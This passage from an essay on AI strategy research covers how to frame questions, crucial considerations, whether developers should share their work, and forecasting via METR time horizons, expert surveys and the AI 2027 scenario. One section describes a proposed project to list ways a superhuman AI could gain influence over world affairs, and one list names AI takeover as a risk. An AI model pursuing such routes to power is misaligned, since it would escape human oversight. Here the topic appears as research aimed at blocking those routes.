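Research has also made some open questions more precise. Muehlhauser's question 20 was how much a sudden takeoff would depend on slow physical experiments. Forethought estimated that a thousandfold increase in AI research effort would bring more than a century of technological progress in a decade if research needed only thinking. It then raised the requirement to ten thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The extra factor of ten, which is the quantity Muehlhauser asked about,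 is an assumption.

### From a list to a project

Disentanglement turns a question on such a list into work a researcher can start. Number 4, for example, is "What can we do to reduce the risk of an AI arms race?" A researcher might first ask who is racing, since rival companies and rival governments need different remedies, and then why a race is dangerous. One reason is that the leader may skip safety work for fear of being overtaken. How serious that is depends on how long the safety work takes, how far ahead the leader is, and whether each side can see what the other is doing. A safety engineer could study the first, a market analyst the second, and a verification specialist the third.

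The answer to the analyst's question could change what a foundation funds. If the leader is two years ahead and the safety work takes six months, the leader could pause on its own. If the lead is only two months, a pause would need an agreement with rivals, and the foundation might fund diplomacy instead. Some in the field think a shortage of disentanglement holds back AI policy work as a whole.

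Splitting a problem this way can easily produce questions that no decision depends on, and people miss this because a precise question looks like progress. The foundation would do the same thing whether the lead was 22 months or 24, so a year spent refining the estimate would be wasted.

One protection is to group questions by the strategy they serve, so that readers can see which plan each answer would affect. The research agenda *AI governance to avoid extinction* has a separate set of questions for each scenario of how governments handle AI. The questions for a lightly regulated world are mostly about how to improve it modestly and how to move from it to either an American national project or an "Off Switch" strategy, which means building the capacity to halt dangerous development.

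Another method is to mark how ready each question is for research. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* came out of a January 2015 workshop on futures with many powerful AI systems instead of one. The group labelled some projects "concrete" because they were more likely to come with specific questions and feasible methods. The rest were open questions or broad directions, and the group did not try to rank them.

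Grace and Muehlhauser, in *Project guide*, show what a specified project looks like. The task is to compile a list of concrete ways in which an AI that outperforms people in every cognitive job might gain influence over world affairs. They say who should do it (someone who knows a broad range of methods in computer science and robotics) and set out five steps:

1. Collect ideas by thinking, asking people who have studied the problem, and reading forum threads and fiction.
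2. Investigate how plausible each idea is, and work out some details.
3. Check for ideas that would be hazardous to publish, for example because they are destructive, not obvious, and feasible without a superintelligence.
4. Organise the rest and summarise each in an academic style.
5. Discuss any overall lessons.

They also list related work, five journals that might publish the result, and a reason why the editors would want it, so a graduate student could begin the next day. Muehlhauser planned several hundred such proposals. A few would be summaries of three to five pages, and the rest would be two-sentence descriptions until a promising researcher asked for more.

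Grace and Muehlhauser give two reasons for the project. Knowing the routes to power would help people block them, for instance through better security, and would show whether blocking them is feasible. Concrete scenarios would also make people take AI risk more seriously. These aims can conflict, because the most vivid scenario may not be the most likely, and a researcher who wants to persuade has a reason to keep it on the list even if it is unlikely. The guide would be better if it named a decision that the finished list could change.

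### Crucial considerations and deliberation ladders

A researcher can answer a good question correctly and still recommend the wrong thing if a crucial consideration outside the question reverses the conclusion. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom calls a sequence of such considerations a deliberation ladder and uses the decision whether to vote in a national election as an example.

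1. Vote, to put the better candidate into office.
2. Don't, because one vote is extremely unlikely to matter and your time has better uses.
3. Vote, because a president affects millions of lives, so even a chance of one in several million justifies the trip.
4. Don't. Your vote can matter only if the election is close, and then about half the voters are choosing the wrong candidate. So either the candidates are about equally good or voters can hardly tell which is better.
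5. Vote, because you are a much better judge than the typical voter.
6. Don't, because almost everybody thinks that, and psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident.
7. Vote, because anyone who has reasoned through six steps must be exceptionally shrewd.
8. Don't, because someone so exceptional should spend the time on something more valuable.
9. Vote, or your friends may think you odd or disloyal, and you will lose influence that you could have used for good.
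10. Don't, because standing up for your convictions stimulates discussion, and your friends may think you're clever.

Bostrom leaves the eleventh step of the ladder blank. The ladder is partly a joke, but it shows that people will feel sure of their answer whichever step they stop at.

A formula makes the reversals less mysterious. Let *p* be the chance that your vote decides the election, *V* the value of getting the better candidate, *q* the chance that you pick that candidate, *c* the cost of your time and *s* the social effects of voting. Then

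value of voting = *p* × *V* × (2*q* − 1) − *c* + *s*

The term 2*q* − 1 is there because a decisive vote for the worse candidate does as much harm as one for the better candidate does good. Suppose *p* is one in ten million and the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, so that *V* is $30 billion. Then *p* × *V* is $3,000. A voter who is right 55 per cent of the time contributes $300, and one who is right 50 per cent of the time contributes nothing. If voting takes time worth $1,000, the voter would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to contribute more than that, leaving social effects aside.

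Each step in the ladder changes one or two of these quantities, and the earlier steps still count. The second step is about *p*, the third about *V*, the next four mostly about *q*, the eighth about *c* and the last two about *s*. So someone who estimates all five doesn't need to switch from one answer to the other. AI strategy is harder because a new step often adds a term nobody had thought of.

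Bostrom's other ladder is closer to AI. Should we favour more funding for "X-Tech", an imaginary technology with many peaceful uses? It could lead to new weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps not. But if someone will build it anyway, responsible people should get there first. If they are already ahead, more money only shortens the time to prepare. On the other hand, people may prepare seriously only after a huge project has begun, and a project that starts earlier takes longer to finish, which would favour starting now. Then again, it might be safer for superintelligence to arrive before X-Tech, which is a reason to oppose the funding. Finally, opposing it would annoy the scientists whose help we need on more specific issues, which favours neither supporting nor opposing it.

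People often make the mistake of stopping at the first reversal, perhaps because overturning the obvious view feels like a discovery. In this ladder, someone who stopped there would campaign against X-Tech because of the weapons without asking who would build it instead.

In one real case, participants in the 2011 workshop considered whether humanity should speed up whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a particular brain on a computer. There were arguments on both sides, and timing was the tiebreaker. Work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which seemed worse, so they concluded that humanity should not accelerate it. In the forum discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, Wei Dai asked whether the same argument counted against accelerating other AI research, and a researcher at the Singularity Institute agreed that it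 did.

Wei Dai took the argument further. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of rational choice, because it seemed to help people building unfriendly AI as much as those building Friendly AI. Another commenter objected that if a catastrophe is coming anyway, bringing it closer doesn't make it more likely, while even a small chance of success reduces the long-term risk. On this view, Wei Dai should have carried on. They disagreed partly about how hard each kind of AI would be to build, which neither could settle.

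As partial remedies, Bostrom suggests avoiding hasty or irrevocable action, paying for more analysis, and assuming that a new argument changes the expected value by less than it seems to. He also looks for signposts, which are subgoals that we have strong reason to think point in the right direction. In a "very tentative" list, he favours international peace, solutions to the control problem (how to make an AI do what its designers intend) and a larger lead for whoever is ahead in AI. He counts faster progress in computer hardware and in AI itself as undesirable, and puts a question mark beside economic growth.

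### Should AI developers share their work?

A larger lead is the least obvious of these signposts, since most people would rather no one got too far ahead. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) explains why a lead might help. The paper examines whether developers should release their source code promptly and publish their scientific ideas freely, and Bostrom's answer depends on the time horizon and on whose welfare counts.

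| Time scale and people considered | Verdict on sharing code and science | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | Good | More people can use existing techniques at little cost |
| Medium term | Probably good if one developer chooses it; unclear if a law or norm requires it | Sharing helps research along but may reduce the incentive to pay for it |
| Long term, people alive today | Leans towards good | If progress is faster, more of them live to benefit |
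| Long term, all generations | Leans towards bad | A closer race leaves less room for safety |

The near-term case is simple, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Over the medium term, companies might spend less on research if competitors could use the results for free. But they would still have some reasons to invest. For example, they could sell services that go with free software, and the best researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

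In the long term, the main worry is that if everyone has the same algorithms, the leaders will be closer together and more groups will be near the front. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes six more months of work. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead could be overtaken by a less careful rival. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more groups near the front also makes it likelier that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards.

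People alive today have a reason to accept some of this risk. Almost 1 per cent of them die each year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might greatly reduce the death rate. If it ended nearly all deaths, bringing it forward by a year would save almost 1 per cent of the present population. Counting only those people, that would justify up to about one percentage point of extra extinction risk. If future generations count equally, the same trade is terrible, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed, and very little of that future would be lost by waiting a year.

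But a catastrophe would also kill people alive today, and Bostrom expects openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress. If openness brought superintelligence forward by a month, the gain would justify less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra risk of catastrophe. So even someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably oppose openness if it made the race much closer.

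There are also long-term arguments for openness. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that giving AI to as many people as possible would stop a small group from gaining overwhelming power. Bostrom agrees that openness makes such a monopoly less likely, but worries that it also makes global coordination harder, which could be disastrous if some future weapon is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. Openness could also improve safety by involving outside researchers. Developers fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, because they get more feedback on its abilities.

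Bostrom then resolves part of the conflict by separating the kinds of information developers might share. Sharing safety techniques seems good on every view, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Openness about a project's goals and governance is also generally good, because rivals who expect to benefit from a project's success have less reason to race against it. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but it might also encourage competitors.

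He also considers sharing everything now and stopping when the final stage approaches. Most of what developers publish early would have spread by then anyway. The drawback is that a policy developers can reverse doesn't commit them to sharing the benefits later. Such reversals do happen, as when OpenAI, which advertised openness in its name, stopped publishing how it builds its leading models.

The analysis has few numbers, and Bostrom calls it preliminary. It's still useful to a funder, who can support the sharing of safety methods without first deciding how much future generations matter.

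### Rules for deciding what to work on

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed three tests for choosing work, which Katja Grace summarised in *Superintelligence 29*, her notes for a reading group. The work should be time-sensitive, so that an early answer is worth much more than a late one. Most questions in mathematics and philosophy fail this test, since people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer them later. The work should also be robustly good, meaning good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and responsive to effort, so that a little more work achieves a lot. Bostrom thought strategic analysis, especially the search for crucial considerations, passed all three tests, as did building a community of capable people and donors who can respond to its findings.

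One of Grace's readers doubted the second test. Suppose one project is certain to do 1 unit of good, while another has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 4 of harm. The second is worth 3 units on average, so a rule that prefers the safe project chooses the one with the lower expected value. The one defence the reader could see was that people may overestimate the benefits of their projects. If the true gain were 5 units instead of 10, the risky project would be worth only half a unit on average, and the safe one would be better. People who are fond of their own plans probably make this mistake, but Bostrom's rule would be stronger if he had argued for it.

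The time-sensitivity test can also count against working on AI risk. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the search company Baidu, compared the work to combating overpopulation on Mars, a problem too distant to work on productively. A reader replied that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to see coming. The point at which technical safety work becomes possible might be harder to foresee, and it could come after it is too late to act.

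Convergence Analysis has a different rule, which is to work at the highest level (values, strategy or tactics) that is still sensitive to new information. If no plausible finding about values would change the strategy, a researcher should move down to strategy. The rule keeps people from perfecting the details of a plan that a higher-level argument could overturn. But in a field with many undiscovered crucial considerations, almost every level stays sensitive to new information, so a researcher who follows the rule strictly may never reach tactics.

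Allan Dafoe, who led the group that became GovAI, advised people to explore the field before looking for the most important question. Newcomers can't judge importance well, and they may spend a year on a question because it was the first one that sounded important. Exploration can continue indefinitely, though, so anyone who follows this advice should set a date for choosing a question.

Researchers following these rules would approach openness differently. One using Bostrom's tests might work out how companies can share safety techniques without revealing other secrets, because this looks good whether or not future generations count. One using Convergence's rule would start with how much future generations count, and would move on to the effects of a closer race only if further argument seemed unlikely to change anyone's view. A newcomer following Dafoe would first read about chips, export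 controls and company structure, and might find that openness matters less than who owns the computers.

Dafoe's advice suits someone entering the field, Convergence's rule suits someone who can tell which assumptions are shaky, and Bostrom's tests are most useful to a funder choosing among finished proposals.

### Forethought's map, and whose concerns a list reflects

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a recent example of mapping. Forethought's researchers began with a thought experiment in which all the changes of the century after 1925 happen in ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. They then asked what might happen if AI compressed the next century in the same way, and looked for decisions that would come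 too fast for existing institutions to handle.

They call the most important of these developments "grand challenges", and counted a development as one if the way people handle it would significantly affect the value of present and future life. The list includes:

- AI systems taking control from people
- New weapons, such as engineered diseases and swarms of tiny drones
- Small groups using AI to seize power, or regimes using it to make their values permanent
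- The rights and welfare of digital minds
- Ownership of resources in space
- Competition that rewards the most reckless
- Damage to society's ability to reason, for instance through AI persuasion

They also count missed benefits as a challenge, such as growth that makes only a few people rich.

A second filter is whether a problem needs work now. Forethought prioritizes problems that will arise before superintelligence can help with them, and problems where the chance to act will close early. Space law qualifies because governments may reach major new agreements by around 2027, and the last significant treaty has lasted nearly 60 years. Nanotechnology mostly doesn't qualify because it will probably come late, though Forethought would still like a few people to become experts in it.

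The map helps researchers find crucial considerations, because problems that look separate turn out to affect each other. For example, merging all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also make a power grab by a few people easier. Someone who studied only AI takeover could recommend the merger without noticing that risk.

The first filter is weak because a great many developments could significantly affect the value of the future, and Forethought sets no threshold and gives no ranking. The researchers say that the list is incomplete and that most of the important developments may be ones nobody has imagined. The list also overlaps heavily with the topics Forethought planned to study in 2026, such as seizures of power and the governance of space. Forethought may study those topics because the list showed them to be important,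 or it may have listed them because it was already interested in them.

One way to check is to compare lists from different groups. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, written by the Future of Life Institute for its grant applicants, begins with jobs lost to automation, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It has no heading for space or the rights of digital minds, while Forethought discusses work mainly as part of the concentration of wealth. The survey is about a decade older, which explains some of the difference. Its age seems to explain less of the difference over jobs, because people were losing jobs to machines long before either group existed and still are.

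The institute expected that some of its questions would prove less useful than others and that important ones were missing, so it invited applicants to propose their own. It also thanked dozens of contributors, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Many of the others, among them Muehlhauser, Grace, Yudkowsky and Tallinn, already knew one another from earlier work on AI risk. A long list of contributors is weak evidence of breadth if most of them come from the same circle. A funder would learn more by showing the questions to a trade unionist or a Chinese arms-control specialist and asking what they would add.

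## Forecasting how AI will develop

Funders need to consider both when an intelligence explosion might start and how sudden it would be, because a grant that makes sense under one forecast can waste money under another.

### Which choices depend on the forecast

The date when superintelligence arrives determines which projects can finish in time. If superintelligence is twenty years away, a foundation can pay for doctoral students who need five years to qualify. If it is two years away, those students won't finish in time, and the foundation would do more by recruiting experienced engineers from other work. A very early date might leave too little time for strategy research.

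Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly superintelligence follows human-level AI, determines whether people have time to react. If takeoff lasted ten years, governments could see what trouble the first human-level systems caused and write laws in response. Few legislatures could pass a law in six months, so in a takeoff that fast, any rules would have to be in force beforehand. A fast takeoff also makes a small lead more valuable. A company that started two months ahead of its rivals might finish with far more capable systems, which strengthens the case for early safeguards against a seizure of power.

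Superintelligence could be decades away and still arrive suddenly. People would then have a long time to prepare but no clear signal that it was time to begin.

### Extending a trend

The trend that forecasters extend most often comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring an AI system by its 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts.

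METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then gets six attempts at the same task. METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises, roughly

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

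where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80 per cent, and it is much shorter. When OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes.

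People often misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

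Time horizons have grown exponentially, but the rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI system will be able to complete a task that takes a working month, or 167 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, that will take roughly 300 days (early March 2027). At 131 days per doubling it will take about 440 days (late July 2027), and at 196 days about 660 (early March 2028). The true doubling times may be slightly longer, because in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' scores. If the slowest doubling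 time were 207 days instead of 196, the total would be 700 days.

The starting point is as uncertain as the speed. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current test set has too few tasks that the best models fail. The problem had already appeared with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for that model was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The table repeats the calculation with 5 and 66 hours as starting points.

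| Horizon today | Days to 167 hours, doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 450 | 660 | 990 |
| 16 hours | 300 | 440 | 660 |
| 66 hours | 120 | 175 | 260 |

The answers range from four months to almost three years, and every one of them assumes that the trend continues.

METR's choice of tasks also affects the trend. When it revised its collection in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the others.

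The recent pace of progress may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post about the January figures, links the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies already spend a sizable fraction of their computing power on this training and can't multiply that amount as quickly. Growth could instead speed up if AI systems do more of the research.

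### From test tasks to real work

Even a reliable horizon of 167 hours would not mean that an AI system could replace an employee for a month. METR compares its test-takers to new hires or freelancers, who start out knowing little about the project. Someone who already knows the code would finish much sooner. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He cites METR's own list of differences from real work: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes.

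In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with records of real work inside Google and OpenAI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's chart gave tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected a gap, perhaps as large as tenfold, because insiders work faster than newcomers. If the OpenAI ratio also held for longer tasks, a working month on METR's scale would be about five hours of an insider's work.

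But performance on real work is also rising quickly. The Russian technology site iXBT reported OpenAI's latest figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs them.

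On 20 November, METR released harder tests, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while judgment lags behind coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

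This weakness matters for takeoff speed. Developers can train a model on coding problems because a computer can check the answers at once, but they can't train it the same way to choose a research direction, because the result may take months to appear. If AI systems stay poor at such choices, people will have to keep making them, which would limit how much AI can speed up AI research.

### Asking experts

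Surveys can cover abilities that METR's tasks leave out, since a researcher can ask about any kind of work. But the answers depend heavily on exactly what the researcher asks.

In 2023, AI Impacts ran a large survey of AI researchers, which was published in a journal in 2026. It asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The combined forecast, which assumed that science continues without disruption, gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The survey also asked about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of that by 2116.

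An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Yet the survey's two dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, are 69 years apart. The respondents may have pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation", or they may not have had a settled view. A strategist who quotes only 2047 has picked one of two answers to nearly the same question. The responses were also about three years old when the journal published them, a long time in this field.

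The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, including superforecasters, who have very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

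Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that people easily overlook. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent. If half of that 80 per cent falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent, so the median date would be later without the condition. The panel was also predicting when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, and they might not agree until well after it is built.

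A median also does not show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts were far less extreme than the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

Poor answer options can also distort a survey. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, criticises a question that asked panellists to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the critic's reading, even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. A panellist who expects much less still has to choose "slow", so readers will overestimate how much progress that panellist expects.

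There is good evidence that experts have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by the time it did so in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). After a later round of forecasts on AI research, the institute judged from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). AI researchers have also shortened their forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving moved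 13 years earlier.

People who expect faster progress have done better on some questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The forecasters' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030.

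Correctly predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is only weak evidence for the 2030 date, because a system can do well on tests without being able to do the whole job. But the panels that expected slower progress got the scores wrong, so it seems reasonable to move their dates earlier. Nobody has a good way to estimate how much earlier, and a correction based on their benchmark errors may be too large for forecasts about real work.

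### Writing out a scenario

METR's trend and these surveys provide little information about what happens after AI matches people, because METR compares AI systems with human workers and the surveys mostly ask when AI will overtake them. A detailed scenario has to describe the later steps as well.

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The team started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, writing one period at a time until they reached an ending, and then wrote a second, more hopeful one. They also ran tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, and collected comments from more than a hundred readers. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent.

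The dates rested partly on a computer model of about 300 lines, which used METR's time horizons. Some of its simulations assumed superexponential growth, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, ten doublings take 26 months, twenty take 35, and any number takes less than 40. If every doubling took four months, ten would take 40 months and twenty would take 80. On the accelerating curve, a system that needs twenty doublings instead of ten, because its time horizon starts about a thousand times shorter, reaches the goal only nine months later. The assumed shape of the curve therefore affects the date more than any measurement of current systems does.

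A physicist who writes as titotal attacked this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). titotal argued that a model should have either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that the *AI 2027* model had neither. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked the critique before it was published. He had also released a new version of the model, which titotal said addressed some of the objections but left most of them unresolved.

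In reply, the authors admitted that the model was imperfect but called it the "least bad" one available. They said that publishing it had let people see where the dates came from, criticise them and build something better. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of the critique but argued that flawed models still had practical value. Its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when running the code. Other forum users answered that a bad model can be worse than none. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson, who repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

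Both sides have a point. Someone choosing a career has to assume some date, and a published model is easier to correct than a hunch. But many readers see the year in the title and never look at the 300 lines, so the model can make them more confident without giving them much evidence.

### Checking AI 2027 against events

Early assessments of the scenario were harsh. In August 2025, commenters on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the scenario's curve required an 80 per cent time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. One commenter doubted that any model would reach four hours that year. In the scenario, AI systems also scored 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August, but the best actual score was about 75 per cent.

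In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would take about three. Claude Mythos Preview then reached an 80 per cent horizon of four hours in early 2026, by Naam's reading of METR's chart. This was only a few months later than the curve predicted, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

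The central claim of the *AI 2027* scenario is that AI will speed up AI research. The first detailed outside evidence came in November 2026, from four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They credited about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put this several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be "happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

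Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing. Rodriguez reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

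Naam also calculates that the original scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than a hundred. The schedule could still be running early, because research can speed up even if each AI system handles only short pieces of it, as long as researchers run many at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously. In that case, the scenario would be nearly right about when AI speeds up research but wrong about how. This matters for takeoff speed, because people who assign and check short tasks can slow research in a way that a fully automated laboratory would not.

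### Why a vivid scenario feels too likely

Each detail in a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance. Even at 90 per cent per step, the chance is only about 35 per cent.

People don't naturally do this multiplication. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break. The invasion made a break feel more likely by supplying a reason for it.

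Showing that *AI 2027* is improbable as written doesn't show that superintelligence by 2030 is improbable, since many other sequences of events could lead to it. A scenario is more useful for finding steps that a plan has overlooked than for estimating a date. Estimating a date requires considering the different routes to superintelligence and how likely it is that at least one of them happens by then.

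### Acting on forecasts that disagree

As of late 2026, serious forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI or an intelligence explosion range from 2027 to around 2050. A foundation can first look for decisions that would be the same under all of them, so it doesn't have to choose one before spending anything.

| Decision | If the explosion starts in 2027 | If it starts around 2030 | If it starts around 2050 |
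|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for independent measurement inside AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help companies share safety techniques | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research how to verify a slowdown | Only methods that could work within months | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for new doctoral students | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Spend the whole budget within two years | Yes | Probably | No |

The work in the first two rows can go ahead now. Independent measurement looks especially good because it helps whichever date is right and would also narrow the disagreement. METR has access to Anthropic only if the company chooses to give it, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. Funding alone won't fix that, so the foundation might also support laws that require access.

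For the other rows, the foundation needs probabilities, but rough ones may be enough. Suppose the doctoral programme is worthless if the explosion starts by 2031, and the foundation gives that a 40 per cent chance. The programme's expected value is then 60 per cent of what it would be if superintelligence were certain to be far away. If the programme was three times as good as the next option before this adjustment, it is still the better choice. If it was only slightly better, the foundation should fund something quicker.

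It can also name in advance the signs that would change its mind. Four are worth watching:

- **Success on longer real tasks.** OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026. If AI is close to taking over research, that share should keep climbing through 2027, and the weakest kinds of work should catch up. If it stalls at around half, Naam's view becomes more convincing.
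- **Judgment.** METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. If they began to adopt such tests for their own work, sceptics would lose one of their best arguments.
- **Cost compared with people.** The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human researchers get better results for the money than an AI system. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and newer models may do better. A horizon in the hundreds of thousands of dollars would suggest that AI could carry whole research projects.
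- **Pace at other companies.** OpenAI's version of a general capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is a much smaller acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. If AI is driving the speed-up, rivals with similar systems should soon show it too. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its pace should fall back towards theirs.

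The foundation should write down the thresholds and the responses before the results come in. For example, it could decide now to stop admitting doctoral students if OpenAI's agents pass 70 per cent on the longer tasks and a second company's progress doubles in speed. Without such a rule, people who expected an early explosion and people who expected a late one will probably both read the next results as confirmation.

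## Modelling how companies and states will act

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive don't cover how companies and governments will react to the foundation's grants. Suppose the foundation uses a grant to persuade one AI company to spend six more months on testing, which cuts the chance that the company's system causes a disaster from 20 to 10 per cent. The delay gives a rival, whose system carries a 30 per cent risk, an even chance of finishing first. The overall risk is then the average of 10 and 30 per cent, which is 20 per cent, the same as before the grant. If the rival also waits six months, the grant halves the risk.

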